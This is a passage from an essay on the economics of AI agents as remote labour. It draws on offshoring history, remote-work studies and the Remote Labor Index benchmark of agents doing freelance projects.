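| Work that takes an expert to judge | A legal opinion | Rarely, because checking costs nearly as much as doing the work |
| Work with one chance | A live sales negotiation | No, because a failed attempt loses the customer |

With logos, the buyer's time soon becomes the limit. If an agent produces one excellent logo in a thousand, the drafts may cost almost nothing, but reviewing all thousand for ten seconds each takes nearly three hours. If it never produces an excellent one, Rosen's remark about singers applies fully, and no number of lesser logos can replace an excellent one.

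When answers are either right or wrong, a buyer can also have several workers vote. If three people are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. But Erol and colleagues found that voting among repeated answers from the same language model rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the cost.

Many office jobs combine several of these kinds of work. In a spreadsheet made by an agent, the formulas may be easy to test, but the assumption about next year's sales is not. The agent's work can therefore have a high overall acceptance rate even though the most valuable part of the job still needs a skilled person.

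### Which way the bias runs

The lower bound on buyers' gain holds only if the human price and hours used to calculate it are for work as good as the agent's. In the Rosen example, a good bookkeeper charges $40 an hour and a mediocre one charges $10. If an agent as good as the $40 bookkeeper costs $4 an hour, the buyer saves $36 an hour. Using the mediocre bookkeeper's rate gives a saving of only $6, which makes the lower bound far too low.

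The argument from wages can lead to the opposite mistake, overvaluing the agent. Suppose the $4 agent is only as good as the $10 bookkeeper, but someone values it at the pay of the $40 one. The saving appears to be $36 an hour, which puts the floor at $3.6 billion for 100 million hours of skilled bookkeeping. Under Rosen's formula, two agent hours can replace one skilled hour. Delegating each hour of work also takes $20 of the buyer's time, so the two agent hours cost $48 in total, compared with $60 for the skilled hour. The saving is then $12, and the floor falls to $1.2 billion. If two agent hours can't replace a skilled one, this work adds nothing to the floor.

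A ceiling based on cheap freelancers is too low for any agent that does better work than they do, and it can be too low even for an agent that does no better. Suppose a beginner would attempt the café's spreadsheet for $50, with the same 30 percent chance of success as the agent. With $25 of checking, the attempt costs $75 and is worth only $60, so the manager never hires beginners. If the agent's attempt costs $5, the total with checking is $30, and the attempt is worth buying.

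## Why cheap remote labour often goes unused

An outsider could build the café's spreadsheet from a written brief. Much office work is harder to hand over, and a buyer may have no use for an outsider's help even when it is free.

### Imagining a free assistant

In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, Gwern proposes a test for people who struggle to find uses for AI: whether they could hand a task, by email, to a capable person who worked for free but knew nothing about them. If they couldn't, the limits of AI are not the obstacle, because human intelligence wouldn't help either. They can run the test by hiring a remote assistant and treating the money as already spent, or by playing the assistant themselves, answering their own emails as if they had amnesia and using only what a stranger could access.

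Gwern expects most people to find few tasks suitable for outsourcing. Some companies that supply remote executive assistants won't assign one until the client has filled in forms and taken a short course on using an assistant.

Gwern argues that organizations have adapted to working without cheap machine intelligence, since any that badly needed it would have failed long ago. The survivors arranged their work around people, who were all they could hire, and this left few valuable "AI-shaped holes" for an agent to fill. Some employees also have reasons to resist change. Someone whose career depends on nobody reading certain data will resist a data scientist who wants to read it as much as a machine.

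This account rests on anecdotes and is probably too strong. Many clients in Stanton and Thomas's data posted a job and hired nobody, but even they had already found a task for an outsider and written it down. So some work that roughly suits outsiders does exist.

### Two readings of the same evidence

Gwern's main example is a short essay about why cats bite people who are petting them, which took an hour or two to write and seemed worth about $100. Comments from several language models added less than 5 percent of that value. Gwern was spending about $50 a month on AI and would have struggled to spend twice that.

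Yet Gwern thought the models of 2024 could probably have written the essay from a one-sentence idea. They would have needed further training to imitate Gwern's style, and the ability to search Gwern's notes and edit the website's files directly. A draft within ten seconds of the idea would have been worth $100 to Gwern. With about ten such ideas a month, Gwern would gladly have spent $1,000 a month on AI.

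The same models were therefore worth $50 or $1,000 a month to the same writer, depending on how the work was organized. Unused cheap labour is good evidence that agents are worth little to a buyer who doesn't change how work is organized. If a free assistant wouldn't save you any time, an equally capable agent that works in the same way won't either. But unused labour is little evidence of what agents would be worth to a buyer who reorganizes.

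A free human assistant would have failed the test in this example because nobody reads a writer's whole archive and replies in ten seconds. That failure shows only that more intelligence wouldn't help if access and reply speed stayed the same. An agent with wider access and faster replies might still be useful.

Reorganizing to use outside labour is expensive, and a low hourly price can matter a lot because it lets a firm recover that expense sooner. Suppose a distributor would have to spend $60,000 putting its records in order before outsiders could use them. Outsiders could then do 2,000 hours of work a year, worth $30 an hour to the firm. With contractors at $25 an hour, the firm would gain $10,000 a year and need six years to recover the $60,000, so it does nothing. With an agent at $4 an hour, it would gain $52,000 a year and recover the money in about 14 months.

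Before the agent became available, the distributor bought no remote labour, and a small cut in contractors' rates wouldn't have changed that. Its past purchases therefore couldn't be used to estimate how much it would buy at $4.

Gwern expects reorganization to be slow. Steam power and the internet took a long time to have large effects, partly because new organizations had to replace old ones. The first reading may therefore describe the next year or two reasonably well but the next twenty years poorly.

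### Why firms employ people

Economists have a much older explanation of why firms don't buy all their work from outsiders. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist at all if prices can direct production. A worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager orders it, not because of relative prices.

Coase answered that using the market has a cost. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for pay. This suits an employer who can't say in advance what work she will need. Coase thought this difficulty mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main requirements at the start.

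These costs can outweigh a low hourly rate. Stanton and Thomas estimated that finding a freelancer takes $107 worth of effort per hire. If she charges $10 an hour for a two-hour job, the client's total cost is $127. An employee who earns $40 an hour and has two hours to spare can do the job for $80. The freelancer becomes cheaper if the client keeps hiring her, but the arrangement then starts to resemble employment.

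Coase also observed that a sales tax applies to market transactions but not to the same transactions inside a firm, so it encourages firms to do more themselves. A freelance platform's commission has a similar effect.

An AI agent on subscription is more like an employee in Coase's account of the firm than a freelancer, because one contract covers whatever the user asks for, within limits. Demand for freelance work may be low partly because buyers have to arrange each job separately, which they largely avoid with a subscription agent.

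### Measuring the cost of distance

Distance can make work more expensive even when the worker doesn't need colleagues. For *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* (2023), Atkin, Schoar and Shinde set up a data-entry business in Chennai, India, and randomly assigned 235 workers to work in an office or at home for eight weeks. Both groups had the same tasks, laptops, pay rules and 35-hour week. The people at home made 18 percent fewer correct entries per minute. Two-thirds of the gap appeared on the first day, and the rest came from slower learning. The gap was wider on difficult tasks.

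The assignment was random, so this result can't be explained by weaker workers choosing to stay at home. The workers who preferred home had been 12 percent faster in tests before the job began. But many homes in Chennai are crowded and noisy, so the figure may not apply to a professional with a quiet study. Working from home for part of the week can also help a company keep its staff. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomized trial with 1,612 employees of a Chinese technology company, in which this arrangement cut the quit rate by a third.

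Work that people must do together brings further difficulties. Lyons (2016), in *Team Production in International Labor Markets*, hired 324 programmers from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh on oDesk (now Upwork). She grouped them into 162 pairs and asked each pair to add three features to existing code within about a day. Each pair had one specialist in code that runs in the user's browser and one in code that runs on the server. Lyons randomly varied whether the two came from the same country and whether they could work together in an online team room. Programmers who had to work separately didn't know who their partners were.

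Lyons found that working as a team rather than separately raised programmers' output by 30 percent when both came from the same country and reduced it by 33 percent when they didn't. The mixed pairs did worse even though everyone could communicate in English and the time zones were similar. Lyons found no sign that people disliked foreign partners, but she did find signs that the mixed pairs had trouble communicating without realizing it.

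These were strangers on a one-day job with no manager to help them, so an established team might do much better. A low hourly rate can also be misleading. Lyons accepted bids of no more than $4 an hour, but the average pair cost $36 and finished only about one of the three features.

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied established teams of software engineers at a large American online retailer, where colleagues must review code before it goes live. Some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked apart, which was a bigger change for the teams that had sat together. The study used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in those teams with the change in the split teams over the same period.

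The data covered 1,055 engineers and about 174,000 review comments. Before the closure, engineers who sat with their teams received 1.92 more comments on each piece of code than engineers on split teams. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 1.47 comments, which implies that sitting together had raised feedback by 18.3 percent. The lost comments were disproportionately ones that a machine-learning classifier rated as helpful.

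Working a ten-minute walk from teammates reduced feedback as much as working several states away. When a new hire in another location joined a team that had sat together, feedback fell sharply even among the original members, who still shared an office. Teams tended to move a whole meeting online if one person couldn't attend in person, which probably weakened contact among the rest. A manager comparing a cheap remote recruit with a more expensive local one would have to consider this lost feedback as well as pay.

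But distance also let senior engineers write more code, apparently because they spent less time helping teammates. For junior engineers, the loss could last. When the firm told people to return to the office three days a week, engineers whose teams came back together became 1.4 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to introduce serious bugs, which appeared in 3.5 percent of all code changes.

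Habit may also keep buyers from hiring good workers. *Diasporas and Outsourcing* (Ghani, Kerr and Stanton, 2013) examined oDesk contracts from 2005 to 2010 and used names to identify clients outside India who were probably of Indian origin. These clients were 16 percent more likely than others to hire in India. The difference was clearest on the first contract, when clients of Indian origin chose workers in India 39 percent of the time and other clients did so 32 percent of the time.

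On later contracts, experience mattered more than origin. Clients who had already hired successfully in India hired there 35 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for those who had never hired there. Some of that gap must reflect lasting differences in what clients wanted. But a good first result outside India also made clients less likely to try India next, so they were not testing every option.

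Ghani and colleagues attribute buyers' preference for workers who share their culture mainly to taste. They found little support for the idea that shared culture makes work easier to explain, and the preference was stronger for simple jobs than for skilled ones. The study is therefore better evidence that buyers stick with what they know than that work is hard to explain across cultures.

### Comparing an agent with a remote worker

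Agents lower some of these costs and raise others. Most of the 2025 and 2026 evidence here comes from tests rather than from firms' daily use of agents, so it indicates the direction of each change more reliably than its size.

Explaining a job to an agent takes less time when the context is already written down, because the agent can read it in minutes. A person needs many explanations only once, but Patel doubted that the agents of 2025 could learn on the job in the same way. Suppose a remote worker needs ten hours of explanation at the start and ten minutes for each job, while an agent needs half an hour for every job. The agent takes less of the manager's time only if there are fewer than 30 jobs.

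The retailer's engineers who had spent more time sitting with their teams kept writing better code even after everyone started working from home. By contrast, a comment on an agent's code may improve only that piece of code, unless someone adds the lesson to the agent's instructions.

Agents most clearly reduce waiting. If a contractor on the other side of the world returns each draft overnight, four rounds of corrections take most of a week. An agent that returns drafts in minutes lets the manager correct them while she still remembers what she wanted. But she has to read each draft, so her availability soon limits how fast the work goes.

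With AI agents, supervision shifts from watching effort to checking results. In Chennai, laptop cameras photographed home workers every 15 minutes to make sure they did their own typing. Agents don't need this kind of monitoring, but checking their work can cost far more than running them, as it did with GPT-5 in OpenAI's GDPval test.

Clients can usually check a good freelancer's work less as they come to trust the freelancer. It is harder to cut back on checking an agent whose results vary between attempts at the same task, as Claude Opus's did on 11 of the 25 banking tasks in Bank-World. One good result on such a task doesn't make it safe to stop checking.

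Confidentiality remains a problem and may get worse. Any outsider is more useful with access to more files, and because an agent can read everything, the buyer has a reason to share more with it than with a contractor. Gwern didn't want to send AI companies the contents of an entire computer, and the companies wouldn't supply their models to run on it. A firm can instead run a model with freely downloadable weights on its own machines, but then it has to maintain the system itself.

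Liability may also cost the buyer more with an agent than with a freelancer. A freelancer who does bad work risks a poor rating and, under a fixed-price contract, may not get paid. An agent has no livelihood to lose, so the buyer's protection depends on what the agent's provider promises. If the buyer pays only for successful outcomes, the provider bears the cost of failures the buyer notices. The buyer still bears the damage from mistakes she misses, unless the contract makes the provider liable for it.

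Turnover costs are probably lower with AI agents. Emanuel and colleagues found that while the offices were closed, engineers who had trained on teams that sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs, taking their training with them. A firm that stores an agent's instructions on its own computers doesn't lose them when a competitor hires its staff. But a provider can change or withdraw a model, and the firm then has to test its instructions again.

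The biggest saving may come from preparing one AI agent and copying it. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 writing down how it handles claims and testing an agent on them. If 100 copies use the result, the preparation costs $200 per copy. A manual would help 100 new contractors too, but each would still have to learn it. However, every copy of the agent repeats any mistake in the instructions. Because the preparation cost is spread over all the copies, an insurer with thousands of similar claims has a much stronger reason to reorganize its work for agents than a writer with ten ideas a month.

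## What happened when firms could offshore office work

Firms have gained access to much cheaper remote labour before. In the late 1990s, better phone lines and the internet let American and European companies send office work to India and the Philippines. Both countries built huge export industries on this work, but most of the American jobs that economists had considered likely to move abroad stayed in the United States.

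### Which tasks move abroad

The standard model of this episode comes from Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's *Trading Tasks* (2006). It treats production as a set of tasks, ranked by how much extra labour each one takes when done abroad. A task that takes one hour at home takes β · t(i) hours abroad, where i is the task's place in the ranking, from 0 (easiest to offshore) to 1 (hardest). Better communications lower β, which makes every task easier to offshore.

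Home workers earn w an hour and foreign workers earn w*. Firms send tasks abroad until the next one would save them nothing. The cut-off task, I, is the one for which

w = β · t(I) · w*

Suppose home workers earn $40 an hour and foreign workers earn $10. With β at 1, the easiest task takes two foreign hours, the hardest takes six, and the rest are spread evenly between them. The easiest task costs $20 abroad instead of $40 at home. The task in the middle of the ranking takes four foreign hours, so it costs $40 in either place. Firms therefore move only half the tasks, even though foreign labour is 75 percent cheaper per hour. The tasks they move cost $30 on average, which lowers the average cost of all tasks from $40 to $35.

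Now suppose communications improve and β falls by 10 percent. Most of the saving comes from tasks already abroad, which become 10 percent cheaper. That saves $1.50 per task, averaged over all tasks. Firms also increase the share of tasks they send abroad from 50 to 61 percent, but this adds only about 22 cents to the saving because the newly moved tasks cost nearly as much abroad as at home.

This saving can raise the wages of the workers whose tasks are leaving. Costs fall most in the industries that use the most of this labour, so those industries expand and hire more of it. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect. It is one of three effects on the home wage:

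change in w = −(change in Ω) + μ₁ · (change in p) − μ₂ · dI/(1 − I)

The changes in w, Ω and p are percentages. Ω is the average cost of the tasks divided by the home wage, or 35/40 in the example. The first term is the productivity effect. The second term depends on p, the relative price of goods that use a lot of this labour, which may fall as firms produce more of them. The third term reflects people looking for other work after their tasks have moved. μ₁ and μ₂ measure how strongly these last two effects change wages. Both are zero in the simplest case, a small country that sells two goods at world prices and has two kinds of labour. In that case, each 1 percent fall in β would raise the home wage in the example by about 0.75 percent, or 30 cents.

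The productivity effect comes from offshored tasks becoming cheaper, so it is zero when firms have not yet offshored any. Early offshoring can therefore displace workers without benefiting them much. AI agents might have a similar effect when firms first adopt them.

Who gains also depends on who keeps the difference between home and foreign wages. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg point out that a firm pays the foreign wage when it offshores a task, but saves nothing by hiring an immigrant to do the same task, because the immigrant earns the home wage. AI agents would likewise have little productivity effect unless competition pushed their price well below the home wage.

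In the model, distance wastes only the foreign worker's time. If foreign labour cost $1 an hour, even the hardest task would cost $6 abroad, and firms would offshore every task. In practice, the effort of delegating could still lead firms to keep some tasks at home.

### The wage gap and the price gap

Filipino call-centre workers earn between about $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with an American average of about $2,866, according to *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). The gap can be even wider in programming. The South Asian programmers in Lyons's experiment had bid no more than $4 an hour, below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25.

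Clients don't save the full difference in wages, because vendors have overheads. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in 2025 with about 1.9 million workers, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That is about $21,000 per worker, or 61 percent of the average American call-centre wage of $34,400 a year. The comparison is rough, because American employers have overheads too and the Philippine figure includes work other than answering calls. But it suggests that clients save about half, rather than the nine-tenths that the lowest Filipino wages might imply.

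### Two decades of growth

India exported $6.2 billion of software and related services in 2000–01, according to the Government of India. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) puts the industry's exports at $246 billion in the year to March 2026. The earlier Philippine figures are from Oxford Business Group's *From strength to strength*.

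| | Start | Middle | Latest | Yearly growth, start to middle | Yearly growth since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian exports | $6.2 billion (2000–01) | $17.7 billion (2004–05) | $246 billion (2025–26) | 30% | 13% |
| Philippine revenue | $1.55 billion (2004) | $15.5 billion (2013) | $40 billion (2025) | 29% | 8% |
| Philippine jobs | 101,000 (2004) | 900,000 (2013) | 1.9 million (2025) | 28% | 6% |

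These dollar figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and the Indian series may not cover exactly the same activities throughout. Not all of the rise from the $224 billion reported for the previous year is growth. Nasscom has since raised its estimate of that year's total revenue by $14 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*.

The growth was fast for an industry but slow compared with the size of the potential market. In 2004–05, a Government of India survey estimated that all countries together had tapped only 10 percent of that market. If India's exports had kept growing at 30 percent a year, they would have risen tenfold in about nine years, but they averaged 13 percent and took about 18.

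Vendors could hire quickly when they had customers. Employment in Indian business-process outsourcing, which includes call centres and back-office work, grew 52.6 percent a year to 348,000 in 2004–05, according to Rediff's *IT sector employee base tops 1 million*. This suggests that clients' caution partly explains the slow adjustment. The export totals can't show how much it explains, because they reflect both clients' demand and vendors' capacity.

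### What became of the jobs marked as offshorable

Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs could move abroad. The Cato Institute's *Offshore Miscalculations* quotes his caveat that he was counting jobs that might be offshorable, "not the number that actually would be offshored". His public warnings about tens of millions of workers made a stronger impression than this caveat.

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to census data on job growth over roughly the following decade. Across 414 occupations, he found no relationship between how easily Blinder thought a job could be moved offshore and how fast it grew.

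Of the 26 "highly offshorable" occupations for which Ozimek had data, 15 gained jobs and 11 lost them, according to a New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Data-entry work shrank, while the number of actuaries grew. Together, the 26 occupations lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

Working from home grew most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. Firms used the new technology partly to let Americans work remotely instead of hiring abroad. Even on Upwork, where American clients could hire from almost anywhere, they hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country.

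Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, which benefits when firms hire remotely, and his data end in about 2017. His test also can't show how fast each occupation would have grown without offshoring. If programming jobs would have grown by 30 percent, but offshoring cut that growth to 10 percent, programming would still look like a healthy occupation.

Other research also found small overall effects. Blinder and Krueger's survey found no systematic link between offshorability and either wages or layoffs. In *Immigration, Offshoring and American Jobs*, Ottaviano, Peri and Wright tested a version of the Trading Tasks model and found that offshoring had no effect on the employment of US-born workers. They also found that offshore workers mostly did tasks of intermediate complexity.

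Offshoring can have small overall effects and still cause large losses for some people. *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms* estimates that a 10 percent increase in employment at a company's foreign affiliates raises its American employment by 1.3 percent. But some of this offshoring reduced jobs at other firms in the same industry. *Do multinational firms export jobs?* (Oldenski, 2019) reports that less educated workers and those doing routine tasks were more likely to lose jobs or pay.

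However, an article by Munyikwa, Simon, Sojourner and Mykerezi, listed among the Upjohn Institute's 2025 publications, argues that American companies are offshoring high-paying jobs that suit remote work. Blinder may have been early about these jobs, since many firms only learned to manage remote staff during the pandemic.

### What this implies about elasticity

Clients seem to have responded to cheaper labour by buying more office work in total, rather than just moving a fixed amount of it offshore. The Philippine industry alone added about 800,000 jobs between 2004 and 2013, more than four times the number lost in the 26 American occupations over a partly overlapping decade. Some jobs may also have been lost in other countries, which this comparison leaves out.

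It is much harder to say how much more work firms buy when the price falls. If clients saved half and Indian exports grew 40-fold, the constant-elasticity formula would give an elasticity above 5. That would be a bad estimate for agents, because much of the growth came from clients switching suppliers, from firms that were late to start offshoring, and from the spread of computers, which would have raised demand for programmers at any price.

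The record is therefore better evidence that demand is not fixed than that it is highly elastic. It also covers only a moderate price cut, so it doesn't show how much work a client that offshored a job at half the cost would buy at a tenth of the cost.

### Offshore work and AI in late 2026

Both industries were still growing when agents became widely available, but employment was growing more slowly than revenue. Nasscom estimated that Indian technology revenue rose 6.1 percent in the year to March 2026, while headcount rose 2.3 percent, to 5.95 million.

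India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025 (Das, 2026, *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*). The 2025 figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of the five, laid off nearly 20,000 people, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Infosys had 332,542 employees in September 2026, only 551 more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*).

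Contact centres in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million. But *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the industry's trade body, IBPAP, cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. IBPAP also cut its revenue target from $59 billion to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion, according to *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026).

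Ammachchi describes this as growth without jobs, and attributes it largely to automation and to clients paying for outcomes instead of hours. But the targets imply almost no change in revenue per worker. The old one implied $23,600 in 2028, and the new ones imply $23,400 to $23,600. IBPAP now expects lower sales than it did in 2022, but about the same number of workers per dollar of sales. AI could still explain the lower sales forecast if clients are using agents themselves instead of buying from vendors. Other possible explanations are an overambitious original target and American proposals to discourage offshoring, both of which The Straits Times discusses.

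Prices provide clearer evidence that AI is replacing some of the work. Crisil Ratings, an Indian credit-rating agency, said in July that AI was increasing pressure on prices and leading clients to renegotiate contracts, according to IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). But AI can't fully explain the sector's slowdown, which had already lasted four years and which Crisil also blamed on weak spending by clients.

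Software maintenance and customer support are losing work to AI, according to a November Nasscom report covered in Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). AI now does more of the routine code analysis and testing, and it handles more simple customer enquiries. Nasscom says revenue from such services is under pressure and that some clients are bringing work back in-house. But cheaper development is also making custom software affordable for smaller businesses and old systems worth replacing.

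Differences in elasticity between services would produce this pattern. When the price of maintenance halves, a bank doesn't need twice as much of it, so its spending falls. A small manufacturer that could never afford its own ordering system may now buy one. Nasscom represents the vendors, so it has reason to emphasize the new business but not to exaggerate the decline in the old.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes a stronger claim for call centres. Rogelberg reports that Slok argues AI has made calls cheaper, so companies have bought more of them. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Slok points out that Philippine employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, and that unemployment has fallen in both India and the Philippines.

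Most of that period came before AI could handle many calls, so the growth is weak evidence of AI's effect. A study led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer-support workers by an average of 14 percent. If vendors passed the whole saving on to clients, employment would rise by 14 percent if the elasticity of demand were 2, stay the same if it were 1, and fall by about 6 percent if it were 0.5. The industry was already growing for other reasons, which could hide any of these effects.

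An assistant that helps a worker is also different from an agent that handles the whole call. Salesforce, an American software company, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer-service jobs as it adopted agents. The Philippine totals for 2025 predate the much more capable agents of 2026. Layoffs there can also be hard to see, because employers may put workers on unpaid "floating status" for up to six months without dismissing them. Former employees accuse the outsourcing company TTEC of doing this to at least 1,500 people, though they blame the loss of a client's contract, not AI.

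### Why offshoring volumes probably understate demand for agents

Offshoring had limits that don't apply to agents in the same way. In a survey by the consulting firm A.T. Kearney, cited in The New York Sun's *A 'Shore' Thing*, 80 percent of respondents reported problems with cultural and language differences, and 49 percent reported a lack of skills offshore. A vendor has to find and train another thousand English-speaking accountants and persuade some of them to work at night, while a provider of agents needs more computing capacity to expand.

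Demand also pushes up the wages of offshore workers. In the earlier example, if competition for staff raised the foreign wage from $10 to $12.50, the share of tasks worth moving would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent. The volume of offshoring therefore understates how much work firms would have bought if labour had stayed cheap. Agents can also become scarce and expensive when computing is short, but providers don't have to wait for new workers to be trained.

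In other ways, today's offshore volume overstates how much work agents can do on their own. Vendors manage the work as well as doing it, and they usually correct mistakes. An agent that can answer most calls may still be unable to take over the contract, because the client would have to handle the remaining calls and check the agent's work.

Offshoring volumes probably understate how much work firms would eventually buy from agents that matched offshore staff, mainly because the price could fall much further. The volumes are a better guide to which work firms will buy from agents first. Clients have already written instructions for offshored work, separated it from other jobs and agreed on how to measure the results, so much of the reorganizing is done. A firm may find it easier to replace a claims processor in Manila with an agent than one in Ohio who sits beside the underwriters, even though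 replacing the worker in Ohio would save more in wages.

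## Tests of agents on paid freelance projects

Like offshored work, freelance projects usually come with written instructions, an agreed price and a definite end product, which makes them convenient for testing agents. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, gave this as its reason for building a benchmark from freelance work. In October 2025, the best agent matched the professional's work on 2.5 percent of the benchmark's projects. By November 2026, the best agent did so on 41.3 percent.

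### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which Scale AI developed with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. They mostly bought samples of past projects, at an average of $41 each, rather than commissioning new work. They collected 550 projects from these freelancers and discarded more than half as incomplete or unsuitable. The final set of 240 also includes 33 projects found elsewhere online and used with their creators' permission.

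Each project consists of a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. One brief is for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover that the client supplies. Another is for a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. The professionals reported that projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

Clients paid $143,991 for all 240 projects. That is $600 per project, or about $21 an hour, though half of the projects cost $200 or less. (Mazeika and colleagues give the mean price as $632.60, which doesn't quite fit their total.)

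The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out jobs that require talking to people, such as tutoring, and back-end development (programming the parts of a website that users don't see). Judges had to be able to inspect the result in a web browser, so a large share of the index is design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

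These exclusions could bias the score in either direction. Agents are good at programming, so including more back-end development would probably raise it, but including jobs that depend on understanding a client over several conversations might lower it.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They don't use a checklist, because a design can meet every item and still look amateurish. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

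Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, reports that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, with three people voting on each project. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, since two judges who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of the work would agree about 95 percent of the time by both rejecting nearly everything. Agreement will be a better test of the judging now that agents succeed more often.

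### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also reports scores of 21.3 percent for its Opus 5.5, 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 completed only one more project than Astra, but Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many as Fable 5.1.

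Some early reports gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluation had covered only 218 projects, of which 35 passed, when the US government restricted access to the model. The later score of 15.8 percent, for all 240 projects, implies that about three of the remaining 22 passed. That is close to the success rate on the first 218, as one would expect if the missing projects were typical. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty.

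The agents' working conditions also improved over time. In the first round, they could spend at most $30 per project. They also had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of at least $50. A second agent also criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

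Some of the increase from 2.5 to 15.8 percent must therefore come from better conditions, but they can't explain all of it. The three models in the July round had much the same setup, yet their scores ranged from 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5 to 15.8 percent for Fable 5. Fable 5 did have three times the budget, mainly because its tokens cost more.

The failures in the first round fit this explanation. Evaluators rejected 35.7 percent of the failed projects at least partly because they were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early, and 17.6 percent because files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format. More time and better software can fix many of these problems. The most common complaint, made about 45.6 percent of the failed projects, was that the work looked childish or amateurish, and fixing that depends more on the model. The few successes were mostly sound effects and other audio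 work, logos and advertising images, written reports and data retrieval.

The best score has doubled about every three months since October 2025. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) warns against projecting this rate forward, since the score can't exceed 100 percent. From 41.3 percent, it can double only once more.

### Longer projects were not harder

Researchers often summarize an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. This works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, as they tend to be in programming. But in the July results, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken the professional. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't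 do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

This matters for the agents' value because longer projects generally cost clients more. If a $2,000 project is as likely to succeed as a $200 one, an attempt at it is worth ten times as much. The agent doesn't necessarily cost ten times as much to run, so it makes sense to try agents on some of the expensive projects first. A buyer who starts with the smallest jobs, assuming they are the easiest, could miss most of the saving.

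### An automated judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the evaluators with an AI agent. The automated judge opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted it until it accepted about 3 percent of the work of four earlier models, in line with human judges. They then gave it work from two newer models:

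| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even assuming the automated judge passed every project that people accepted, people had rejected about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed and more than half of the Opus 4.8 projects it passed. A client who relied on such a judge would pay for a lot of bad work.

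One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how this can happen. The brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice the flaws, and agents are still bad at operating 3D modeling software.

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and the critic that reviewed drafts during the July tests improved the results. An AI reviewer can therefore help improve work even if it is too lenient to decide whether the client should pay for it.

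### When an attempt is worth its cost

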